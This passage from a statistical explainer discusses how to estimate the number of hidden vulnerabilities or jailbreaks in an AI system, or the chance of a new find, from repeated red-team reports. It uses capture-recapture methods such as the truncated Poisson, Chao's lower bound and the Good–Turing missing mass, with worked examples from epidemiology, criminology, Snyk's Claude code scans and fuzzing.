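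More testing leaves fewer vulnerabilities hidden and makes the estimate more precise. If the total in the worked example really was 59 and the developer doubled the testing effort, the developer would expect to miss about 6 vulnerabilities instead of 19. The standard error would fall from 7.7 to about 3.

Truncation also reduces the information in the data. Meng calculates that 55 zero-truncated counts in one dataset provide about as much information on λ as 36 ordinary Poisson counts would, and warns against "deceptively large samples". By the same calculation, the 40 counts in the worked example are equivalent to about 27 ordinary counts.

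### A single known vulnerability

With one known vulnerability and one report of it, the best-fitting λ is zero, for the same reason that the truncated estimate of μp was zero after a single find. The estimate of f0 is therefore infinite. The same is true of any file without repeats, however long, because S/n is then 1.

If a second tester reports the same vulnerability, λ rises to 1.59 and f0 falls to 0.26. A third report raises λ to 2.82 and lowers f0 to 0.06. In the earlier hypothetical case of six companies that each reported a jailbreak in Fable 5, f0 would be 0.0025 if all six reported the same one and infinite if they all reported different ones.

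No decision should depend on figures like these. If the true λ is 1, the expected number of hidden vulnerabilities is 0.58 for each known one. An analyst who had to estimate λ from a single known vulnerability would never get close to that ratio. The estimated ratio would be infinite 58% of the time, 0.26 in another 29% of cases, and 0.06 or less in the remaining 13%.

The uncertainty is just as large when one works backwards from the data. A single vulnerability with two reports is consistent, at the 95% level, with any λ between about 0.05 and 7.2. At the lower end the formula gives about 19 hidden vulnerabilities, and at the upper end it gives fewer than 0.001. (These limits come directly from the truncated probabilities, because the variance formula above is an approximation for large samples.)

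One mistaken match can also determine the result when few vulnerabilities are known. In the 40-vulnerability file, deleting one of the second reports raises f0 only from 19 to 20. With a single known vulnerability, the same deletion changes the estimate from a quarter of a vulnerability to infinity. An official who hears that two companies reported the same jailbreak would therefore need to know whether they found the same thing, and whether one heard about it from the other, before drawing any conclusion.

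### From cholera to police records

The method is a century old. M'Kendrick, an army doctor, applied it to a cholera outbreak in an Indian village with 223 houses. Of these, 168 had no cases, 32 had one, 16 had two, 6 had three and 1 had four. An ordinary Poisson distribution fits these figures badly because far too many houses had no cases.

M'Kendrick suspected that most of those houses had never been exposed. He therefore ignored the 168 and used the other counts to estimate how many houses had been at risk. His formula was simpler than maximum likelihood. If Q is the sum of the squared counts, then

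N ≈ S² / (Q − S).

This works because S should be about Nλ and Q − S about Nλ², and houses with no cases add nothing to either. In the village S was 86 and Q was 166, which gave 92.45, and M'Kendrick rounded this up to 93. (The same formula gives 59 for the 40-vulnerability example, in agreement with maximum likelihood.)

M'Kendrick concluded that 93 houses probably shared an infected well, and a local investigation found an infected well that supplied part of the village. This was good evidence for his explanation, but it did not test the figure of 93 because he did not report how many houses used the well. The figure was also uncertain, as Meng refitted the data by maximum likelihood and estimated 88 houses, with a 95% interval from 63 to 117.

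Later researchers used the method to estimate the number of people who avoid being counted. In capture-recapture, ecologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many they catch again. Single-list capture-recapture applies this idea to people, using one register in which a person can appear several times. Van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen, in *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records*, applied a truncated Poisson model to drunk drivers and illegal gun owners. Cheng, Eck and Crawford (2019), in *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set*, review the wider family of methods, whose uses include estimating numbers of drug users, war casualties and terrorist plots.

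A Dutch study of immigrants without legal status illustrates why the population has to be closed. Van der Heijden and colleagues used 1995 police records from four cities, which included 1,880 people who had been apprehended but not effectively expelled. Of these, 235 had been apprehended more than once. Applying the basic formula to these counts gives a total of about 7,080 people, including about 5,200 whom the police had never apprehended.

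The records also covered 2,036 people whom the authorities had sent back to their home countries. Only 37 of them appeared more than once, since they had to return to the Netherlands before the police could apprehend them again. The researchers therefore left this group out of their analysis. The formula would have put its total at about 48,000. A developer who patches each jailbreak after the first report creates the same problem, because the missing repeats make the hidden population look larger than it is.

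*A Covariate Adjustment for Zero-Truncated Approaches* (Böhning and van der Heijden, 2009) gives an example of a poor fit. The data were a list of 3,346 methamphetamine users who had contacted treatment institutions in Bangkok in 2001. The truncated Poisson estimate of the total was 15,325, with a 95% interval from 13,989 to 16,661. But that fit implies about 363 people with two contacts and almost nobody with five or more, while the list had 163 people with two and 26 with five or more. Estimating λ only from the people with one or two contacts gave a total of 33,664, which Böhning and van der Heijden considered more reasonable. The first interval was narrow because it allowed for chance but not for a wrong model. An analyst should therefore compare fitted and observed counts before quoting an interval.

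### Software and AI systems

Software engineers adopted capture-recapture before anyone suggested it for AI. In a 2015 column for USENIX, a computing association, Geer traced the idea to a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta, who studied whether several parallel reviews of a software design could be used to estimate how many flaws no reviewer had found. Geer asked whether the technique could settle an old argument about whether security vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Each fix removes a noticeable share of what attackers could use if vulnerabilities are sparse, but makes little difference if they are dense.

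No one appears to have published a fit of the zero-truncated Poisson model to red-team reports on an AI system. Statistical work on red-teaming has mostly addressed other questions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test result should shift someone's belief between two possible rates of harmful output. In one example, the rate is either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000, and the test has 520 prompts. A test with no harmful outputs multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, and a test with exactly one multiplies them by 1.54, so either result is weak evidence. But a rate per prompt doesn't measure the number of vulnerabilities, since one jailbreak could produce every harmful output in a test.

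Researchers have used related estimators to count the distinct meanings a language model's answers can have. Asking a model the same question several times may not reveal everything it might say. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) treats the missing meanings like species an ecologist has not yet seen. One standard estimator it considers is undefined when every answer has a different meaning, just as the truncated Poisson estimate fails when every vulnerability has been reported only once. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) asked a model one question fifteen times and compared several estimators of how many new meanings a further sample would contain. Two of them overshot because they estimate the larger number of all meanings still unseen. A red team must also distinguish the vulnerabilities that another round of testing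 would find from all those that remain.

Developers could collect suitable data by repeating automated tests. The security company Snyk used five configurations of Claude models and one conventional scanner to look for flaws in the code of small web applications, and ran each configuration five times on each of ten tasks. A developer could run an automated red team against an AI system in the same way and count the runs that found each vulnerability. With only five runs, the binomial version of the estimator would be appropriate.

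## The case for reporting only a minimum, because some vulnerabilities are harder to find

The truncated Poisson estimate assumes that every vulnerability has the same λ, but some are surely harder to find than others. Testers find mostly the easy ones, and because the estimate assumes the hidden ones are just as easy to find, it comes out too low, sometimes by a large factor. Many statisticians have therefore argued that repeated finds can support a minimum for the number of hidden vulnerabilities but not an estimate of it.

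### Skilled testers and hard vulnerabilities

Differences in skill between testers do much less harm than differences in difficulty between vulnerabilities, because reports from experts and beginners still add up to a Poisson count. If one expert files an average of 0.5 reports of each vulnerability and ten beginners each file an average of 0.05, every vulnerability has λ = 0.5 + (10 × 0.05) = 1. Training the beginners would raise λ by the same amount for every vulnerability.

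This works because each tester's skill multiplies all of that tester's rates by the same factor. A specialised skill raises only some of them. If only one tester in a team speaks Welsh, vulnerabilities that appear only in Welsh will have a lower λ than the rest, even if a Welsh speaker could find them easily. The estimate depends on the total rate at which the team reports each vulnerability, and on whether that rate varies between vulnerabilities.

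### A mixture of easy and hard vulnerabilities

Suppose a system has 200 vulnerabilities, of which 100 are easy to find (λ = 2) and 100 are hard (λ = 0.1). Testers would miss about 14 of the easy ones and 90 of the hard ones, so about 104 would stay hidden. The other 96 would have 210 reports in total, an average of 2.19 each. A zero-truncated Poisson distribution with that mean has λ = 1.84, so the model would estimate that only 18 vulnerabilities were hidden.

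| Reports | Expected vulnerabilities | Truncated Poisson fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104.0 | 18.1 |
| 1 | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 27.5 | 30.7 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| 5 or more | 5.3 | 4.5 |

An analyst can see only the last five rows, where the fit looks acceptable. With files of this size, a standard chi-squared test at the 5% level would reject the model only about 10% of the time. The easy vulnerabilities mostly determine the fit because 200 of the 210 reports describe them, but nearly all the undiscovered vulnerabilities are hard ones.

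### Chao's minimum

In the 1980s the statistician Anne Chao derived a minimum that holds however λ varies. Give vulnerability i its own rate λ_i. Its probability of getting no reports is e^(−λ_i), its probability of getting one is λ_i e^(−λ_i), and its probability of getting two is λ_i² e^(−λ_i)/2. Adding these up over all the vulnerabilities gives the expected counts:

f0 = Σ e^(−λ_i)

f1 = Σ λ_i e^(−λ_i)

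2f2 = Σ λ_i² e^(−λ_i)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that, for any two lists of numbers u_i and v_i,

(Σ u_i v_i)² ≤ (Σ u_i²)(Σ v_i²).

Setting u_i = e^(−λ_i/2) and v_i = λ_i e^(−λ_i/2) turns the left-hand side into f1² and the right-hand side into f0 × 2f2. Therefore

f0 ≥ f1² / (2f2).

The analyst then substitutes the observed f1 and f2 for the expected ones. In the mixture, this gives 36.1²/(2 × 27.5), or about 24.

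*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) gives a more intuitive argument for the same result. In the Poisson version, f1/f0 is the average λ of the hidden vulnerabilities, and 2f2/f1 is the average λ of those with exactly one report. Vulnerabilities that testers found once should be at least as easy to find, on average, as those they never found. So f1/f0 is at most 2f2/f1, and rearranging gives Chao's formula. In the mixture the two averages are 0.35 and 1.52, so the minimum is less than a quarter of the true figure.

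By the same argument, the minimum is close to the truth when the hidden vulnerabilities are about as hard to find as those with one report, however much the easier ones vary in difficulty. If every vulnerability has the same λ, Chao's formula and the truncated Poisson estimate should roughly agree. In the earlier file of 40 vulnerabilities, with f1 = 22 and f2 = 11, Chao's formula gives 22 hidden and the truncated Poisson gives 19.

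Chao and Colwell also give a 95% confidence interval, which for the mixture runs from about 10 to 54. The true number of hidden vulnerabilities, 104, is far above this range because the interval covers only the effect of chance on f1 and f2, and not the gap between the minimum and the true number. Someone who read "24 hidden vulnerabilities, 95% interval 10 to 54" without the words "at least" would wrongly conclude that there were probably no more than 54.

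Two adjustments matter for small sets of reports. If each of T testers or runs can report a vulnerability only once, the minimum becomes

((T − 1)/T) × f1² / (2f2).

If no vulnerability has exactly two reports, Chao and Colwell replace f1²/(2f2) with f1(f1 − 1)/2 to avoid dividing by zero. In the hypothetical case of six companies that each reported a different jailbreak in Fable 5, this gives a minimum of 12.5 more jailbreaks, whereas the truncated Poisson estimate was infinite. For a single jailbreak reported once, it gives a minimum of zero, which is correct but uninformative.

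### Zelterman's estimator

Zelterman's 1988 estimator also uses f1 and f2, but it produces an estimate instead of a minimum. For a Poisson count, the probability of two divided by the probability of one is λ/2. Truncation leaves this ratio unchanged, so the analyst can estimate λ as 2f2/f1 and then calculate the total with the usual formula, n/(1 − e^(−λ)). In the mixture, the estimates are 1.52 for λ and 27 for the number of hidden vulnerabilities.

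Böhning and van der Heijden explain that a single Poisson distribution may not fit the whole range of counts but may fit a short stretch of it, and that ones and twos are the counts nearest to the zeros the analyst wants to predict. Chao's formula uses the same counts for a similar reason. A vulnerability with ten reports is so easy to find that hardly any others like it can still be hidden. Whether it had ten reports or twelve makes no difference to the number still hidden, but in the truncated Poisson estimate the two extra reports would raise λ and lower f0.

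Zelterman's estimate of the number of Bangkok drug users, 33,664, was the higher of the two earlier totals. Chao's minimum for the same population is 33,091, more than twice the truncated Poisson estimate.

Zelterman's estimate can also be far too high, because it applies the λ of the hard vulnerabilities to the easy ones. Suppose that a system has 100 very easy vulnerabilities with λ = 10 and ten harder ones with λ = 0.5. Testers would find nearly all of the easy ones and miss about six of the harder ones. Chao's formula gives a minimum of 5 missed vulnerabilities, while Zelterman's gives an estimate of 116. Chao's formula is safer when a file contains many vulnerabilities with many duplicates each.

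### Different totals behind the same counts

No formula could reliably recover the true number of undiscovered vulnerabilities, 104, from the mixture's file, because very different systems would produce almost the same file. For example, a second system could have the same 100 easy vulnerabilities but, in place of the 100 hard ones, 914 that are ten times harder to find (λ = 0.01). Its expected file has 36.1 vulnerabilities with one report, 27.1 with two, 18.0 with three and 9.0 with four. Each of these figures is within half a vulnerability of the original, but the second system has 918 undiscovered vulnerabilities instead of 104. An analyst would need a file more than a thousand times as large to tell the two systems apart reliably, even if they were the only possibilities.

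Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models can predict essentially identical observations from populations of very different sizes, and that even very large samples do not settle which model is right. With a fixed number of runs, the predictions can match exactly. For example, five runs yield only five counts, f1 to f5, and many different mixtures of detection probabilities can produce the same five.

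Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that the problem disappears within many commonly used families of mixtures. For example, an analyst who knows that there are exactly two levels of difficulty can in principle, with enough counts, work out both levels and the number of vulnerabilities at each. But that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the counts. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, summarised the exchange by noting that two families can each be identifiable and still imply different totals for the same data. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models*, noted that the problem remains even if every member of the population has a chance of discovery above some fixed minimum.

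Adding vulnerabilities that testers almost never find barely changes the file, however many there are, so the file cannot rule out a huge hidden number. It can rule out a very small one, because the vulnerabilities with one report imply that others like them went unreported. In *Estimating the number of classes*, Mao and Lindsay (2007) proved that, without restrictions on how λ varies, a confidence interval for the total has to be one-sided. A method that guarantees a 95% upper limit must often give infinity as that limit, and their formula implies that this would happen at least 62% of the time for a system like the mixture. They quote the statistician I. J. Good, who doubted that anyone could usually estimate more than a lower bound on the number of species, since there might always be a great many extremely rare ones.

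Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, conclude that analysts should not estimate a population's total size unless outside knowledge justifies the assumption linking observed members to unobserved ones. Every estimate needs such an assumption, and the data cannot test it. The paper deals with data from several overlapping lists, such as records of civilian deaths in the Kosovo war, but the same reasoning applies to red-teaming. The truncated Poisson model assumes that hidden vulnerabilities have the same λ as known ones, and a red team would need some reason to believe this beyond the model's good fit to the data.

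*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) proposes estimating only the number of members whose chance of discovery is above a chosen threshold. It shows that this keeps the expected error finite, whereas the expected error of an estimate of the full total can be infinite. In the mixture, testers have an 86% chance of finding each easy vulnerability and a 9.5% chance of finding each hard one. With a threshold of 10%, the target would be the 100 easy vulnerabilities, of which about 14 are hidden, while a threshold of 5% would include all 200, of which 104 are hidden.

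A developer could state such a threshold openly, for instance by counting only vulnerabilities that a second team of the same size would have at least a 10% chance of finding. But attackers may put in far more effort than the red team did. With twenty times as much testing, the hard vulnerabilities would have λ = 2 and attackers would find 86% of them.

A minimum is easier to defend than an estimate but less useful to someone who wants to approve a release. If a developer has decided not to release a system with more than 20 hidden vulnerabilities, a minimum of 24 counts against release, but a minimum of 5 doesn't support it because the true number could still be 100.

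*The Rest is Silence* (Moss, Hajič and colleagues, 2025), a musicology paper, shows how to report such a result. An international catalogue of musical sources lists 48,524 composers, and Chao's formula gives a total of at least 78,432, so the paper reports that the catalogue covers at most 62% of composers. Such a minimum can be far below the true total. When applied to only the ten largest institutions in the catalogue, the formula gives 32,989, which is fewer than the composers already listed, because smaller institutions held works by composers whom the large ones rarely or never had. A red team of similar people may miss vulnerabilities in the same way, which would make its minimum too low.

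### Models with varying difficulty

The obvious reply to all this is to let λ vary in the model. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, which makes the counts negative binomial. Rocchetti, Bunge and Böhning (2011), in *Population size estimation based upon ratios of recapture probabilities*, describe a simple way to check and fit this model. For each k, the analyst calculates

r(k) = (k + 1) f_(k+1) / f_k.

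If every vulnerability has the same λ, these ratios should all be about λ. If λ varies, they rise with k, in a straight line if the counts follow a negative binomial distribution. Extending that line back to k = 0 gives an estimate of f1/f0, and therefore of f0.

This method works well when there are plenty of repeats. Rocchetti and colleagues applied it to a collection of 620 Malayan butterfly species, of which 118 had been caught only once and 74 twice. They estimated that 126 species were missing, not far above Chao's minimum of 94. But on almost the same Bangkok data as before, they estimated 57,788 hidden drug users, compared with Chao's minimum of about 29,700. The estimate depends more on the model's shape when the model has to extrapolate further. If the Bangkok estimate is right, the treatment centres had seen only about one drug user in eighteen, whereas the collectors had found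 most of the butterfly species.

In the 200-vulnerability mixture, the ratios are 1.52, 1.97, 2.00 and 2.00. The rise from the first ratio to the second is a sign of unequal difficulty, but it could easily be chance, because with counts this small the first ratio has a standard error of about 0.4. A line through the first two ratios gives 1.08 at k = 0, which implies 33 hidden vulnerabilities, but the true ratio at k = 0 is 0.35.

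Negative binomial models can also be hard to fit. Rocchetti and colleagues call fitting by maximum likelihood surprisingly difficult, and report that an earlier estimator based on the same distribution gave no valid value in several of their examples. When Mao and Lindsay applied that estimator to a list of 1,825 genes, the result amounted to about −2,500 undiscovered genes. Chao's minimum for the same list was about 4,100. Chlebicki and Beręsewicz add that sparse data make the numerical problems worse, and red-team files are likely to be sparse.

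Another approach also reports a minimum but uses more of the counts. Daley and Smith (2016), in *Better lower bounds for missing species*, warn that Chao's formula severely underestimates the total when members differ greatly in how easy they are to find. The first step of their method finds two levels of λ that reproduce f1, f2, f3 and f4 exactly, and later steps add more levels. If the analyst knows the expected counts, each step brings the minimum closer to the true total. The mixture has exactly two levels, so the first step recovers all 104 hidden vulnerabilities from those counts.

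But real counts are whole numbers, and rounding the mixture's expected counts to 36, 28, 18 and 9 changes the answer from 104 to 47. Rounding f2 down to 27 instead of up to 28 makes the calculation divide by zero. Daley and Smith developed their method for DNA sequencing, in which a single sample can contain hundreds of thousands of distinct types. The method falls back on Chao's minimum when the counts cannot support more, which would often happen with only a few dozen vulnerabilities.

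### When the minimum is too high

Chao's formula allows for unequal difficulty but still assumes that every report is genuine. A false report usually has no duplicate, so it adds to f1, which the formula squares. Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden (2018), in *A modification of Chao's lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation*, simulated 500 Poisson counts with λ = 1 and added 500 extra counts of one. The true number of zeros was 186, but Chao's formula gave a minimum of over 2,400.

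Their remedy is to ignore f1 and calculate the minimum from f2 and f3:

f0 ≥ (2/9) × f2³ / f3².

In the simulation this gave 186, the correct number. It also protects against a developer who patches some vulnerabilities after the first report, since those would also add to f1. However, it lowers the minimum when the single reports are genuine. In the mixture the minimum falls from 24 to 14, which is about the number of easy vulnerabilities still hidden.

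Unequal skill can also make the estimate too high when a team is small and each member reports a vulnerability at most once. Suppose five people test a system with 100 equally difficult vulnerabilities. One of them has a 50% chance of finding each vulnerability, and the other four have a 10% chance each. They would miss about 33, but the five-tester version of Chao's formula gives 53. Only the expert finds many of the vulnerabilities, and these single reports raise the estimate just as hard-to-find vulnerabilities would. Automated testing avoids the problem if every run uses the same model and settings.

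### Repeated scans by Claude models

Snyk's repeated scans, described in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), show how much the estimates from these methods can differ on real counts. The scans found flaws in web application code, so the counts don't indicate how many jailbreaks any AI system has.

Snyk compared the Claude models' findings with a list from Snyk Code, its own scanner. The models also reported 161 findings that were not on the list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs, 24 in two, 23 in three, 12 in four and 22 in all five. Snyk did not estimate how many more there were, but its counts are enough to apply each method:

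| Method | Hidden findings |
|---|---|
| Truncated binomial, five runs | 12 |
| Truncated Poisson | 30 |
| Chao's minimum, five runs | 107 |
| Chao's minimum, Poisson | 133 |
| Minimum from f2 and f3, five runs | 3 |
| Minimum from f2 and f3, Poisson | 6 |

The first two figures assume that every finding is equally easy to make, and the counts plainly contradict this. The best-fitting truncated binomial distribution predicts 43 findings in one run, 60 in two, 42 in three, 14 in four and 2 in five. Far more findings than predicted turned up in only one run or in all five, as we would expect if some were obvious and others obscure.

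Chao's minimum allows for some vulnerabilities being harder to find than others, and its five-run version gives 107, with a 95% interval from 58 to 196. But it depends heavily on the 80 findings that appeared only once, and many of those may be false. Tal and colleagues describe the unmatched findings as a mix of false positives, comments on side issues and probable flaws that Snyk Code had missed. If most of the 80 are false, the minimum from f2 and f3 is more suitable, and it is only 3 to 6. Someone would have to check the findings by hand before choosing between the two minimums.

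Repetition alone does not show that a finding is genuine. In one application, all 25 model runs reported a database flaw that Snyk thinks is probably real. In another, all 25 reported a similar flaw in code that never contacts a database, so there was nothing to exploit.

The 161 findings also come from five configurations that behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its medium setting produced 60 of them, 37 of which appeared only once, while Claude Opus 4.6 on its medium setting produced five, all of which appeared more than once. Snyk counted each configuration's findings separately, so a flaw reported by four configurations counts as four findings. Therefore, 107 hidden findings would not mean 107 distinct flaws. Pooling the configurations also makes flaws appear to differ more in difficulty, since a flaw may be easy for one configuration to find and hard for another.

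Snyk sells the scanner that supplied the list, so it has an interest in showing that the models are unreliable, and the paper acknowledges that agreement with the list is not the same as accuracy. The list is still useful for checking what the models missed. Claude Opus 4.6 on its medium setting matched 25 of the listed findings and reported all 25 in every run. None of them appeared in only one run (f1 = 0), so Chao's minimum for that group is zero. But its average recall, the share of listed findings it matched, was only 68%, because it repeatedly missed the same kinds of flaw.

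## The case for estimating the chance of a new find instead of a total

A developer who cannot learn how many vulnerabilities are hidden can still estimate how soon someone would find another one. Some statisticians and software engineers argue that a release decision depends on this rate of discovery anyway. The rate is also easier to estimate than the total, because the method works even if some vulnerabilities are much harder to find than others.

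### A thousand rare vulnerabilities or one common one

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, make the argument for ordinary software. A count of defects ignores how many users each defect threatens. In their example, ten defects that users can reach only through an obscure configuration menu threaten fewer users than one defect on the sign-in screen.

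The same can be true of jailbreaks. Suppose System A has 1,000 hidden vulnerabilities, and each attempt by an attacker has a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting any particular one. The chance of hitting at least one of the 1,000 is 1 in 10,000. System B has only one hidden vulnerability, but each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it. An attacker's next attempt is therefore ten times as likely to succeed against System B.

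This comparison depends on how many attempts attackers make. The table gives the expected number of different vulnerabilities they would find:

| Attempts | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 million | 95 | 1.0 |
| 10 million | 632 | 1.0 |

System A is safer up to about 10,000 attempts. After that, attackers keep finding new vulnerabilities in System A, while System B has only one, which its developer can fix. So the rate of new finds is the better guide for a short period, such as a limited release to a few customers, but the total matters more for a public model that attackers will probe for months.

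### The Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the probability that the next report, drawn as earlier ones were, describes a vulnerability that nobody has reported yet. The standard estimate is the number of vulnerabilities reported exactly once divided by the total number of reports, f1/S. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. In the earlier file of 40 vulnerabilities, the estimate is 22/67, or 0.33, so about one in three further reports should describe a new vulnerability.

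This works because a report removed at random from the 67 describes a vulnerability missing from the other 66 only if it was the sole report of that vulnerability, which is true of 22 of the 67. A report that arrives after 66 others therefore has an estimated 22/67 chance of describing a new vulnerability, and the chance after 67 is almost the same.

The algebra is short. Let q_i be the probability that a report describes vulnerability i. The probability that exactly one of S reports describes it is S q_i (1 − q_i)^(S−1). Adding this up over all vulnerabilities gives the expected value of f1, and dividing by S gives

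E[f1]/S = Σ q_i (1 − q_i)^(S−1).

The term (1 − q_i)^(S−1) is the probability that none of the first S − 1 reports describes vulnerability i, and q_i is the probability that the next report describes it. The sum is therefore the expected missing mass after S − 1 reports.

This argument holds even when the q_i differ, so the estimate does not require homogeneity. The earlier mixture of easy and hard vulnerabilities had 104 hidden, and a very different system with 918 hidden would have produced almost the same file. The missing mass is 0.17 in both, because the extra vulnerabilities in the second system are so hard to find that they hardly affect what the next report describes.

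The estimate still requires each report to be an independent draw with the same probabilities, and duplicates to be matched correctly. The five missed duplicates in the earlier example would raise f1 from 22 to 32 and the estimate from 0.33 to 0.48.

A developer can also use f1 to predict the effect of fixing everything in the file. If the fixes work and create no new weaknesses, another round of the same testing should produce about 22 reports instead of 67. If the developer recorded how many attempts the testers made, dividing f1 by that number gives a rate that is easier to apply to attackers. With 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next one reveals a new vulnerability would be 22/10,000, or about 0.2%.

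Snyk's repeated scans of web applications show the advantage of estimating new finds instead of a total. The methods in the previous section gave estimates of hidden findings ranging from 3 to 133. But 80 findings appeared in only one of the five runs, an average of 16 per run. One more run of every configuration should therefore add about 16 findings, although many of those could be false.

### Margins of error

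A guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003 limits how far the estimate can be from the truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate it because they use the missing mass to study false statements by language models. (They argue that if 20% of birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training to correct it.) With M for the missing mass, the guarantee is that

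|M − f1/S| ≤ 1/S + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/S)

with probability at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, γ is 0.05 and the margin is about 0.63 for 67 reports. The estimate of 0.33 is then compatible with any missing mass from 0 to 0.96. For 10,000 reports the margin falls to 0.05, but few red teams will file that many.

The margin is wide because it has to hold for every possible set of probabilities, and the actual error is usually much smaller. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that the mean squared error is at most about 0.618/S when S is large. For 67 reports, this gives a root mean squared error of at most about 0.10. An estimate of 0.33 is good evidence that the missing mass is not 0.01, but it cannot distinguish 0.25 from 0.40.

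On average, f1/S is slightly too high, by at most 1/S. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore call it a conservative upper bound, but this is true only of the average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 0.293 and the true missing mass averaged 0.277, but the estimate was below the true value in 47% of samples. A developer has only one sample, so they should not treat f1/S as an upper limit. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) offers an estimator with far less bias, but this would make little difference for a small set of reports. With 67 reports, the bias is at most 0.015, while the typical random error is up to 0.10.

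Very small sets of reports remain a problem. If six companies each reported a jailbreak, the estimated chance of a new find would be 0 if they had all found the same one and 1 if they had all found different ones. An estimate of 1 is more sensible than an estimate of infinitely many hidden jailbreaks, but the guaranteed margin of error for six reports is more than 1, so the true chance could still be anything from 0 to 1.

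### Forecasting further finds

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) describes the missing mass and the total as two extremes of one problem, predicting how many new species a further expedition would discover. The answer is the missing mass if the expedition catches a single specimen, and the number of species still unseen if it goes on forever. A developer deciding whether to pay for another round of red-teaming needs the answer for a case between these extremes.

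Suppose the further effort is r times the effort so far. Vulnerability i is still hidden with probability e^(−λ_i), and the further testing would find it with probability 1 − e^(−rλ_i). The expected number of new vulnerabilities is therefore

Σ e^(−λ_i) (1 − e^(−rλ_i)).

Writing 1 − e^(−x) as x − x²/2! + x³/3! − … turns this into a sum of terms of the form λ_i^k e^(−λ_i)/k!. Added up over all vulnerabilities, each of these is the expected value of f_k. This gives the Good–Toulmin formula:

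New vulnerabilities ≈ r f1 − r² f2 + r³ f3 − r⁴ f4 + …

Doubling the total effort means setting r to 1. For the 40-vulnerability file, the Good–Toulmin forecast is then 22 − 11 + 5 − 2 = 14 new vulnerabilities, and the truncated Poisson model gives 13. The difference of 1 is well within the Good–Toulmin forecast's typical error, which is about √(40 + 14), or 7.

In the mixture of easy and hard vulnerabilities, doubling the effort would reveal about 20 more. The Good–Toulmin formula gives that answer from the expected counts. The truncated Poisson model gives 15, which is about a quarter too low, but its estimate of the hidden total was 18 instead of 104, too low by a factor of nearly six. A short forecast depends less on the choice of model because most of the hardest vulnerabilities will stay hidden in the next round too.

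Longer forecasts quickly become unreliable. For the 40-vulnerability file, r = 2 gives 44 − 44 + 40 − 32 = 8 new vulnerabilities, fewer than the 14 forecast for half as much further testing. With r = 3, the forecast is 66 − 99 + 135 − 162 = −60. When r is greater than 1, its powers grow rapidly, so the forecast depends mostly on the few vulnerabilities with the most reports. At r = 3, each vulnerability with four reports subtracts 81, and one with five reports would add 243.

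Statisticians can stabilise the formula by giving the later terms less weight. The best-known version that Eriksson describes gives 26 new vulnerabilities for r = 3, compared with 18 under the truncated Poisson model. Eriksson reports that for up to a doubling, the mean squared error of the original formula is within a factor of two of the best that any method could guarantee. Beyond that, even with smoothing, the longest reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Forecasting further requires an assumption about how common the rare vulnerabilities are, the same difficulty that made the total so hard to estimate.

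### Fuzzing and machine learning

Software testers already use these methods in fuzzing, which automatically tests a program with many generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and the path it takes through the code as its species. An input that crashes the program counts as a new species even if it follows a known path.

In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image-processing library used in many browsers. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was about 8 in 10 million. AFL had caused no crashes. The first input to cause a crash must belong to an unseen species, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance that it reveals a new species.

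This is an advantage over the truncated Poisson model, which needs at least one find. A red team that found no jailbreaks could use the same approach if it sorted all of a model's responses, including harmless ones, into types of behaviour. But sorting them would be difficult, and the result would depend on how finely the red team divided the types. Böhme's framework also assumes that the same input always gives the same result. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an analyst would have to treat the model's random choices as part of the input.

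AFL also breaks the assumption of fixed probabilities, because it makes new inputs by modifying earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme forecast how much of the libjpeg-turbo code AFL would have run at various later times. Eight of eleven forecasts were within about one percentage point. But the forecast made at 10 minutes for 15 minutes was 71.7%, and the actual figure was 83.3%, because AFL had suddenly reached a new part of the program. Red-teamers who build on a successful jailbreak could cause similar jumps.

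Later researchers extended the framework to the risk of stopping a fuzzing campaign too early, as *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) describes. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes ways to check the estimators.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) apply the idea to machine-learning systems that might meet unfamiliar situations after release. They define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all situations with fewer than some chosen number of examples in the data. If that number is one, blind-spot mass is the missing mass. With the number set to five, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% both for wearable motion sensor data and for 275 hospital admissions.

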